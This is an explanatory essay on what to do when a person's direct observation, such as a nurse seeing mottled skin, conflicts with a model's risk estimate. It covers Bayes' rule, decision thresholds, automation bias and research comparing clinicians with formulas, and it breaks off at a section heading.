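# When What a Person Sees Contradicts a Model's Risk Estimate

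## What kind of disagreement is this?

Hospitals, breast-screening programmes and weather services use statistical models to estimate risk, and the people who work with them sometimes see something that contradicts the estimate. Psychologists have compared human and statistical prediction since the 1950s, mostly by asking which is more accurate on average. Someone who has to act on one patient, one image or one storm has the narrower problem of deciding whether to follow the model in that case, before anyone knows the outcome.

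Suppose a hospital ward uses a model that estimates, from pulse, blood pressure and other recorded measurements, each patient's chance of deteriorating badly enough within 24 hours to need intensive care. Ward policy is to call a doctor when the estimate reaches 5%. One evening the estimate is 2% for a woman recovering from an infection, but her nurse sees mottled skin, with purple blotches around both knees. *Narrative review*, a 2019 survey of bedside signs in septic shock, explains that mottling follows a drop in blood flow to the skin. *Mottling score is a strong predictor of 14-day mortality in septic patients* found that, among 259 patients with sepsis or septic shock, more extensive mottling went with a higher chance of death, and that the link was about as strong whatever the patient's blood pressure and heart rate.

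The nurse's observation is *direct perception*, meaning what a person on the spot sees, hears, feels or reads from an image before consulting any model's output. The 2% is a *model estimate*, a probability or score that a rule fitted to many past cases computes from recorded data. The two are in *conflict* because they call for different actions, a doctor now or the next routine check. Estimates that differ but call for the same action are not in conflict. If the nurse had put the risk at 4%, for example, he would still have waited for the routine check. He *overrides* the model if he calls the doctor. He *defers* to it if he leaves the patient until the next check because the screen shows 2%, acting on its estimate instead of his own judgment.

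### Private and shared evidence

The mottling is *private evidence* because the nurse has observed it and the model's inputs don't include it. When a radiologist disagrees with an AI about a mammogram, the evidence is usually *shared*. Both have the same X-ray image, and they disagree about how to interpret it. (The radiologist may know something extra, such as what the woman said about a lump, so one has to check case by case.) Weather forecasting mixes the two. A forecaster indoors has radar, instrument readings and the output of several models, and has to weigh these against what a spotter outdoors reports by phone about the sky.

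The case for deferring to a model depends on whether the person has relevant information that the model lacks. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two settings. If the person has no such information, and new cases resemble the old ones, a model fitted to minimise error is the benchmark for how well the inputs can be used, and people on average fall short of it. If the person does have such information, the model's estimate can be correct given its inputs and still mislead them. I expect the case for deferring in the first setting to be weaker for images than for tables of numbers, because two readers can extract different information from the same pixels.

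A person can have evidence that a model lacks and still forecast less accurately than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise. The model has only X, while the expert sees both X and U. But the expert registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of his own. The model can then be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert's forecasts contain information about U that no model fitted to X could supply.

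Alur and colleagues turn this into a test. They pair patients whose recorded data are nearly identical, swap the physicians' decisions within pairs at random, and repeat the shuffle many times. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled ones, the physicians were using information outside the record. The test showed that physicians used such information when deciding whether to admit or discharge emergency patients with acute bleeding in the gut, although the standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. The test cannot identify what the extra information was, or which individual decisions to trust.

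Nurses' worry is a good but imperfect real example. In *The fifth vital sign*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, across 31,159 patient-shifts. The scores stayed out of the medical record. The risk of a transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day overall and 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4. But the nurses could see the vital signs too, so some of their worry came from evidence a model could also use. They also called a doctor or other clinician in more than nine out of ten cases when their worry rose to 2 or above, and those calls may have prompted some of the transfers.

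People are often unsure which of their information the model lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with child-maltreatment hotline staff who did not know what their risk model took into account. A nurse who doesn't know what a model takes into account can easily count a fact twice, once in the model's estimate and again in his own reasons for distrusting it.

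### What the 2% describes

A risk estimate is an average over a group. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome among people whose recorded data are x. Suppose 1,000 past patients had the same record as the woman on the ward, and 20 of them deteriorated. Suppose also that ten of the 1,000 had mottled skin, and that four of those ten deteriorated, compared with 16 of the other 990. The model's 2% is then correct for the whole group, but the risk for patients who look like her is 40%. The average also reflects the care those patients received. If staff used to treat such patients quickly, a low estimate partly reflects the treatment's success and is a poor reason to withhold treatment.

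An estimate can be wrong for a particular patient because an input is missing. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), the standard score in English hospitals, uses vital signs but leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out. The psychologist Paul Meehl called the extreme version a broken-leg case, in which the formula omits a rare and decisive fact.

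An input can also be present but wrong. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) names late and inconsistent documentation as a limit on the usual warning scores. A blood pressure taken four hours ago, when the patient was well, may not reflect their condition now. This is the easiest failure to fix, because the nurse can take the pressure again and the model can recompute its estimate.

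Recomputing does not help when the patient is unlike the cases used to develop the model. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may keep making confident predictions about such a patient, with nothing on the screen to mark the case as unusual. A whole hospital can also differ from the one where a model was developed. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which a widely used sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

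Perception has its own failures. Poor light can make healthy skin look grey, and a cold room can mottle the skin of a healthy person. *Assessment of Regional Perfusion and Organ Function* notes that mottling is harder to see on darker skin, so a nurse may miss it when it is there. A nurse who has just heard at handover that the patient "looked bad" will see blotches more easily and give too much weight to whatever fits. Fatigue makes people miss things they would have caught at the start of a shift. Vivid details can also mislead. Blood on a pillow from a small nosebleed is hard to forget, but it should change the nurse's judgment only if it is more common among patients who go on to deteriorate than among those who do not.

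### Measuring accuracy

The usual measures of accuracy come from counting. The table below gives invented figures for 10,000 patients, flagged or not by a ward model.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,800 | 8,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases the model flags, here 100 of 200, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, 8,800 of 9,800, or about 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, 100 of 1,100, or about 9%. These numbers are realistic. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a test of a machine-learning score for hospital wards, reports a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0% at its moderate-risk threshold. Raising the threshold increased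 the positive predictive value to 14.2% but reduced the sensitivity to 38.6%.

Half the deteriorations in the table happen to patients without a flag, although each of those patients has only about a 1.1% chance of deteriorating. So a low estimate can be reasonable for each unflagged patient even though many of the deteriorations occur in that group.

The same measures apply to a sign a person sees. *Skin mottling score assesses peripheral tissue hypoperfusion in critically ill patients* reports that, after heart surgery, mottled skin had a specificity of nearly 100% for death in hospital but a sensitivity of only 23%. Mottling in such a patient is therefore alarming, but its absence is little reassurance because most of the patients who died had no mottling.

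Two further measures need more than one table. A model has good *calibration* if its probabilities match how often patients deteriorate. For example, about 2% of the patients to whom it assigns a 2% risk should deteriorate. A model that assigned 2% to every patient in the table would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to visit. The *area under the curve* measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's estimates would ruin its calibration without changing the area under the curve.

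Areas under the curve are hard to compare across studies. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* tested six ward scores on 362,926 hospital encounters and found areas from 0.757 to 0.895. NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, had an area of 0.829 in that study and 0.766 in the eCARTv5 validation, although the formula was the same.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

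*Automation bias* means following a machine's output despite having evidence that should have led one to reject it. The nurse would show it if he saw the mottling but pulled the blanket back up because the model's estimate was only 2%. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal, as it is here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

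Expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions, even when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

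The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, giving a model less weight than its record warrants. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched a model make 15 forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Across the studies, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. After seeing mistakes, they lost confidence in the model more readily than in a person.

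Those participants had the same data as the model, so they were wrong, on average, to prefer their own judgment. The nurse has also seen the knees, so his override alone does not show aversion. People are not always averse to algorithms, either. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews work that also finds *algorithm appreciation*, in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm, and notes that aversion is often stronger among experts.

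The same group of people can make both errors on one task. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians short written cases with AI advice. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. The 16% may be too high, because the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. The advice was also wrong in 11 of every 21 cases, far more often than would be acceptable in a working tool, so these rates will not apply to a ward.

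### Why one outcome cannot settle it

Suppose the nurse calls the doctor and the patient is fine in the morning. This doesn't show that the model was right. If patients with her record and mottled skin deteriorate 20% of the time, four out of five such calls will end this way, and all of them are correct under a policy of calling at a 5% risk. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to how good the decision was. A decision's quality depends on what the person knew, or could have found out, at the time, and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

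People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate, given an 8% risk of death, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the descriptions were otherwise identical. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

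A further difficulty on a ward is that the decision changes the outcome. If the doctor comes and gives fluids, and the patient recovers, nobody learns what would have happened without the call.

Outcomes are more informative over many similar decisions. Among 50 patients with a 2% estimate and mottled knees, about one should deteriorate if the estimate is right for them, and about ten if their true risk is 20%. To use that difference, the ward has to record the estimate, the observation and the action each time, including when the nurse saw the mottling and decided to wait.

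## How far should one observation move a risk estimate?

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, fixes how far a new observation should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A 2% risk means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule multiplies those odds by the observation's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the patient is going to deteriorate than if she is not:

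new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose nurses find mottled skin in 50% of ward patients who go on to deteriorate and in 5% of those who don't. The ratio is 10. Odds of 1 to 49 become 10 to 49, which is a probability of 10/59, or about 17%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients with a 2% risk, 20 deteriorate and ten of those have mottled skin, as do 49 of the other 980. So ten of the 59 mottled patients deteriorate. (The ward where four of ten mottled patients deteriorated had a ratio of about 33, which is why the risk there came out at 40%.)

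The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A ratio of 10 raises a 2% risk more than eightfold, to 17%, but only about doubles a 40% risk, to 87%. When the outcome is very rare, even a high ratio leaves the risk low. Romero-Brufau and colleagues measured a ratio of 17.8 for a nurse's worry score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4. Since the risk of a transfer to intensive care was only 0.15% per patient-day, a score of 4 raised it to 5.8%.

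The likelihood ratio for mottling varies a lot between groups of patients. Among the 373 heart surgery patients in *Skin mottling score assesses peripheral tissue hypoperfusion in critically ill patients*, 11 of the 55 who died had mottled skin, compared with two of the 318 who survived. Those counts give a ratio of about 32 and a sensitivity of 20%, slightly below the 23% in the paper's text. But only 13 patients had mottling, and one more mottled survivor would have cut the ratio to 21. *Microcirculation Monitoring in Septic Shock*, a recent review, describes the sign's sensitivity and specificity in sepsis as moderate. If both were 70%, for example, the ratio would be 2.3.

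### Evidence the model already has

The 17% is right only if the ratio of 10 holds among patients with this woman's record, and it may well not. The model computed its 2% partly from her pulse and blood pressure, and poor circulation affects both of these as well as the skin. Among patients with her pulse and blood pressure, mottling could be common whether or not they deteriorate. If it appears in 60% of those who deteriorate and 30% of those who don't, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 49, and the risk is about 4%.

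The nurse needs the ratio P(S | D, x) / P(S | not D, x), where S is the sign, D is deterioration and x is everything the model has already used. If he leaves out x and uses 10 as the ratio, he counts the poor circulation twice.

In practice, the overlap between an observation and a model's inputs can be large. The heart surgery patients with mottling had a median pulse of 100, against 87 for the others, and produced far less urine. Two measurements, urine output and the time colour takes to return to a pressed fingertip, distinguished mottled from unmottled patients with an area under the curve of 0.93. A model with those two inputs would already have much of the information that mottling provides.

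In sepsis the overlap seems smaller. *Mottling score is a strong predictor of 14-day mortality in septic patients* reports an odds ratio for death of 2.26 for the mottling score, after adjusting for urine output and for lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. *Narrative review* describes a study of septic shock in which mottling predicted death and blood pressure did not. But those patients were very sick, and many would have been on drugs that maintain blood pressure. On an ordinary ward, blood pressure and the skin's appearance may provide more of the same information.

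A nurse's own observations also overlap. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a knee that is painful, swollen and red. These are three aspects of one inflamed joint, so each finding adds less once the doctor knows the others. Cold hands, grey skin and mottled knees probably overlap in the same way. Treating such findings as independent quickly exaggerates the evidence. *Honey authenticity*, on forensic methods for detecting adulterated honey, gives the example of three findings with a ratio of 5 each, which multiply to 125 only if they are independent. When two findings are strongly correlated, it suggests counting just one, to be cautious.

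*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the effect of a second opinion depends on whether it is independent of the first. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't, one flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, but if the AI's flag merely duplicates the doctor's, the probability stays at 6.5%.

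In most cases the person's and the AI's information partly overlap, so Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the person and the AI each use ten equally informative cues, and eight are the same. By their formula, the two judgments together are worth about 11 cues, but someone who treats them as independent weights them as if they were worth 20. Radiologists have ignored overlap like this in experiments. Doing so can make a person's decisions worse with the AI's advice than without it, even when the advice contains real information.

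### The threshold for acting

Whether the difference between 17% and 4% matters depends on the risk at which a call to the doctor becomes worthwhile. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm from not calling about a patient who deteriorates. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as taking the doctor away from someone sicker. At risk p, the expected cost of waiting is pM and the expected cost of calling is (1 − p)F. Calling is better when

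pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10. The nurse should then call at 17% and wait at 4%, so the overlap alone decides the case. (A ward that calls at 5%, and so treats a miss as 19 times as bad, would make the same two choices.)

Raising the odds from 1:49 to at least 1:9 takes a ratio of at least 49/9, or about 5.4. He therefore only needs to judge whether mottling is at least five or six times as common among patients with this record who deteriorate as among those who don't.

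Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H) and credit it to Pauker and Kassirer. B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. So M should include only the harm that a call would have prevented. If a doctor can do little for the patient, M is smaller and the threshold is higher.

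Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula counts outcomes twice when the disease is defined as the event that treatment should prevent. Deterioration on a ward is arguably such a case. In these cases they divide the harm of treatment by the fraction of bad outcomes it prevents. Suppose a doctor's visit counts as 1 unit of harm whoever the patient is, a deterioration counts as 40, and a visit prevents a quarter of deteriorations. Calling the doctor is worthwhile when the risk of deterioration is above 1/(40 × 0.25), or 10%. If a visit prevents only a tenth of deteriorations, the threshold is 25%.

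Some conflicts are about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. A nurse and a model can both put the risk at 7%, and the nurse may still want to call when ward policy is to wait. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* treats a threshold of p for acting as implying that one missed case is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. A nurse who would call at 3% is therefore treating a miss as about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, and examining the patient again won't settle whether that ratio is right.

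### Reassuring observations

Suppose the model's estimate is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, for a man whom the nurse finds sitting up, warm and complaining about his lunch. If patients who are about to deteriorate look like this one-tenth as often as other patients do, the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds fall to 1 to 15 and the risk to about 6%. The nurse can wait if the threshold for calling is 10%, but should still call if it is 5%.

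Only a sign that is common among patients who will be fine and rare among those who won't has a ratio as low as 0.1. The absence of an alarming sign is usually much weaker evidence. Among the heart surgery patients, the ratio for clear skin was 0.8, which would lower a 40% risk only to 35%.

The absence of mottling on the knees may be even less reassuring in patients with darker skin. Jog and Vikram (2023), in *Mottling in septic shock*, studied 108 patients in India with darker skin and severe septic shock. About 20% had visible mottling, although 72% died. The heart surgery paper cites mottling rates of 40% to 80% from other studies of sepsis and septic shock.

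### How reliable is the observer?

The nurse's false alarms limit how far his report should move the estimate. If he raises an alarm about a share f of the patients who would have been fine, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f, even if he raises it about every patient who deteriorates. If he "doesn't like the look of" 30% of the patients who would have been fine, the ratio is at most 3.3, which would raise a 2% risk to about 6%.

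The next table again uses a sign with a true ratio of 10, present in 50% of patients who deteriorate and 5% of those who don't. The nurse never misses mottling, but sometimes reports it on clear skin, perhaps because the light is poor.

| False reports among patients with clear skin | Ratio for the nurse's report | Risk, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 17% |
| 1% | 8.5 | 15% |
| 5% | 5.4 | 9.9% |
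| 10% | 3.8 | 7% |

One false report for every 20 patients with clear skin is enough to bring the risk back below 10%, before any allowance for overlap.

Some observations are so rarely wrong that the model's estimate hardly matters. Suppose the nurse finds the patient unresponsive and gasping. Perhaps only 5% of patients who deteriorate are in that state when a nurse arrives, but if he reports it for just one in 10,000 of the others, the likelihood ratio is 500 and the risk rises from 2% to 91%.

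Meehl's broken-leg case works the same way. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. If a broken leg is a thousand times rarer among people who go out to the movies than among people who stay at home, the 90% estimate falls to about 1%. The example works because a leg in plaster is almost impossible to mistake and hardly anyone with one goes out. Meehl thought the facts clinicians cite against a formula are usually neither as easy to recognize nor as decisive.

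A general impression can still have a high ratio if observers rarely report it. Nurses gave the top worry score at the start of only 12 of about 30,600 patient-shifts, which helps explain that score's ratio of 40.

Different observers also need to mean the same thing by a report. *Narrative review* gives a kappa of 0.87 for mottling scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When two nurses scored their worry about the same patient, their scores matched 70% of the time. They agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating at all, but nurses rated about 98% of patients "not deteriorating" at the start of a shift, so much of that agreement could be due to chance.

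### When the conflict is evidence against the model

A surprising observation is also evidence about whether the record behind the 2% estimate is correct. Suppose 2% of records contain a serious error, such as another patient's blood pressure, and the nurse finds the woman grey, clammy and hard to wake. Suppose also that one in 1,000 patients with a correct record and a 2% estimate look like this, compared with one in five patients whose record is wrong. The observation is then 200 times as common when the record is wrong, so the chance of a serious error in her record rises from 2% to about 80%. The nurse should mostly disregard the estimate and measure her blood pressure again.

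Mottled skin alone would not justify concluding that a patient's record is wrong. If mottling appears in 5% of patients with correct records and 20% of those with wrong ones, seeing it raises the chance of an error in the record only from 2% to about 8%. A nurse who treats every disagreement as proof that the model has failed ignores how often stable patients have mottled skin.

The same reasoning applies when the patient is unlike the cases used to fit the model. Beta-blockers slow the heart, for example, so a patient taking one can be in shock with a normal pulse. If the model doesn't account for the drug, the normal pulse will lower its risk estimate. A nurse who has seen both the drug chart and the patient has a specific reason to give the model's estimate less weight.

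Statisticians have a formal version of this for studies that reuse older data. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) assigns a probability w to the possibility that the old data do not apply to the new case. The starting distribution is (1 − w) times the one from the old data, plus w times a much vaguer one. The vague part has little effect if the new observations fit the old data, but dominates if they conflict badly. Without such a provision, many standard methods produce a compromise between old and new data however extreme the conflict is. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) gets a similar result from "heavy-tailed" distributions, which leave more probability for extreme values and should change the result little when there is no conflict. For a ward, w should come from something like an audit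 of past records, because a nurse who chooses it after seeing the patient can justify any override.

### One patient and many groups

All these figures are frequencies in groups. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that such figures don't apply to an individual. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought the delinquent was certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could predict which. Allport wrote that the delinquent's chances depend on "the pattern of his life", not on frequencies in the population.

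Meehl agreed that every case is unique but thought frequencies still mattered. He imagined a patient who asks how many people die during an operation, and a doctor who answers that the figure is irrelevant because the patient is not a statistic. Nobody would accept that answer, even though the patient will have the operation only once and will either live or die. Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist and early advocate of randomised trials, argued in 1952 that if patients were too different from one another to be counted together, a doctor could learn nothing from past patients.

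Hill's point applies to the nurse, who finds mottled knees alarming because of what happened to other people who had them. If Allport's objection were valid, it would invalidate both the 2% estimate and the nurse's reason for doubting it. Allport was right that knowing more of the causes would improve the prediction, but that is a reason to use both the mottling and the record.

Choosing which group to use is harder. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that any person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and called this the *reference class problem*. He advised using the narrowest group with suitable statistics, according to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. But narrow groups are small, so their rates are less certain. Of the 1,000 patients who share the woman's record, 20 deteriorated, so the true rate is probably between 1% and 3%. Of the ten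 who also had mottled skin, four deteriorated, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Even with few cases like hers, the ward can estimate the likelihood ratio from all its mottled patients and then apply it to the 2%. This assumes that mottling is as strong a sign in patients with her record as in everyone else, which is the overlap problem again. The ward can test that assumption only with more patients who have both the record and the mottling.

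Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) describes Alan Hájek's argument that every interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem, and that even if a correct group exists, people may be unable to identify it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the problem as closely related to one in machine learning, where equally accurate models can give different risk estimates for the same person. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not really a problem, because probabilities are things people construct rather than hidden facts about a case.

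The nurse can act without settling this, because we can compare ways of forming estimates by how well they predict over many patients. Recht shows that when predictions are judged by their average score on a standard measure such as squared error, the best prediction for people with identical data is the rate at which the outcome occurs among them. This result supports the 2% only if the data leave out mottling. Once mottling is included, the group splits in two, and the best prediction for a mottled patient is the rate among the mottled patients, though that rate may not be known.

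### What the nurse would have to know

Hullman and colleagues describe an ideal decision maker who uses both the model's estimate and his private evidence to work out the probability of each outcome, then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. On average, he does at least as well as he would by following the estimate alone, because he could ignore what he saw.

The ideal decision maker knows how often each combination of estimate, observation and outcome occurs. Real people seldom know this, and they can't work it out just from knowing that the model's estimates and their own are well calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients a 2% risk of deteriorating, and 20 of them do. A nurse gives 50 of these patients a 20% risk, and his 20% estimates are also calibrated across all the patients he sees. Anywhere from 0 to 20 of those 50 could still deteriorate.

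Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party. They prove that any such rule will be less accurate than the worse party in some settings, unless it in effect always follows the same party. The one exception is that the rule can safely defer to the other party when that party is completely certain, not just 95% sure.

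The theorem is about the worst case and does not show that combining judgments usually fails. It also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which hospital staff would not. Still, it shows that no formula for combining judgments works in every case without further information. Always deferring to one party, which some philosophers defend on other grounds, avoids this result only by ignoring whatever the other party knows. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make combining judgments work in other cases: independent judgments, or past data on how the two parties' judgments and the outcomes are related.

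Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who knows everything except how closely an AI's forecasts track the truth. If he knew that too, the AI would help whenever it added anything to what he had. Without that knowledge, he can still be sure of a gain if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are unrelated to his own or tend to go the opposite way. If their errors tend to go the same way, a gain is guaranteed only if the AI is more accurate or the person less so. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and large language models and found that their errors did tend to coincide. Prompts that, for example, asked the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably eliminate it.

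## When people overrule a model, how often are they right?

If the ward had recorded every past disagreement between its nurses and its model, it could look up how each one turned out. Most of the evidence comes from other places, such as psychology clinics, hiring offices and courts, where researchers have tracked what happened when people overruled a formula.

Meehl told the broken-leg case most fully in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). In that version, a sociologist's equation uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the movies, and the family doctor reports that he has a broken leg. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none turned up in the 750 cases used to build and check it. The sociologist can still rely on the doctor's report because he knows that injuries of this kind keep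 people at home.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things, but he wanted to judge their exceptions the same way as the formula's predictions, by counting how many came true. In a passage that Recht quotes, he wrote that once a clinician has committed himself to a guess, "we can check up on him actuarially."

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed the results of such checks in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* and concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula do so too often, so they are wrong more often than right when they overrule it. They added that clinicians who overruled it more sparingly might do better than the formula alone, but that nobody had tested this properly.

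Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe an experiment in which people tried to pick past winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have given 14 right answers, but people got fewer on average. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. An earlier experiment, in which experts diagnosed psychosis from a questionnaire, had a similar result. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested how well people do when they can overrule a rule in only a few settings.

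People find too many exceptions partly because they consider cases one at a time. Dawes saw this on the psychology admissions committee at the University of Oregon, which had decided to screen out applicants with low grades and test scores. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he also slipped in any others who seemed to him to have a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated these applicants highly enough for them to have a chance of admission, because for each of them there was an applicant with high scores and a comparable strength.

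### Clinicians against formulas

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), is the best-known summary of the older research. It pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared people's predictions with those of a mechanical rule. The rule was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and clearly less accurate in eight. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. More experienced clinicians did no better against the rules. A later meta-analysis of 48 predictions, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, had similar results. According to Recht, 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinicians.

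These studies compare a person with a formula, but they don't count how often the person is right to overrule it. Many also gave both the same data, as Meehl had asked in 1954, because he wanted to know which was better at combining information. If a clinician who has also examined the patient beats the formula, the examination may be the reason, so Dawes and colleagues regard such a win as ambiguous. For the nurse, though, it doesn't matter whether his advantage comes from reasoning better or from having seen the patient's knees.

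Clinicians with extra information have sometimes predicted better than a formula. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than APACHE II, a standard severity score. A later version, APACHE III, was better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. But extra information often failed to help. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against the formula when the data included an interview.

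In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, parole interviewers met prisoners, saw their records and rated their risk of future crime. Among the prisoners released, none of the interviewers' ratings predicted what happened over the next year, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts from the record reached 0.22, which is still weak. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviewers, because it leaves out the prisoners who worried them most. The board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and refused parole in about 15%, so nobody could check whether those prisoners would have committed crimes if released.

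Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) avoided that problem in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*. They asked students to predict other students' grades from their past grades and courses, sometimes after interviewing them. The predictions were less accurate for the students they had interviewed. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule. Their interviewers didn't notice, and felt they had got to know the student about as well as interviewers who got real answers did. People can apparently build a convincing picture of someone from almost any answers, and then give too little weight to past grades, which predict future grades well.

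An impression from a conversation is very different from a specific sign such as mottled skin, so these experiments are a poor guide to what the nurse should do about the knees. They are more relevant to a nurse who has only a bad feeling about a patient, though some impressions are very informative, as the nurses' highest worry scores were.

### People who can see the model's answer

Researchers have since run many experiments in which people see an AI's answer before giving their own. Hemmer and colleagues (2021) reviewed work on *Human-AI Complementarity* and found 53 articles that reported the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of these.

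Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that required people to make a decision rather than create something.

The outcome also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. People alone correctly identified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In a task identifying birds in pictures, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The people judging reviews too often overruled the AI when it was right.

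These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so more tasks probably now resemble the fake-review task, where overruling the AI reduces accuracy. But in both examples the person and the AI had the same review or picture, so the results don't show what happens when the person also has evidence the AI lacks.

### Hiring managers

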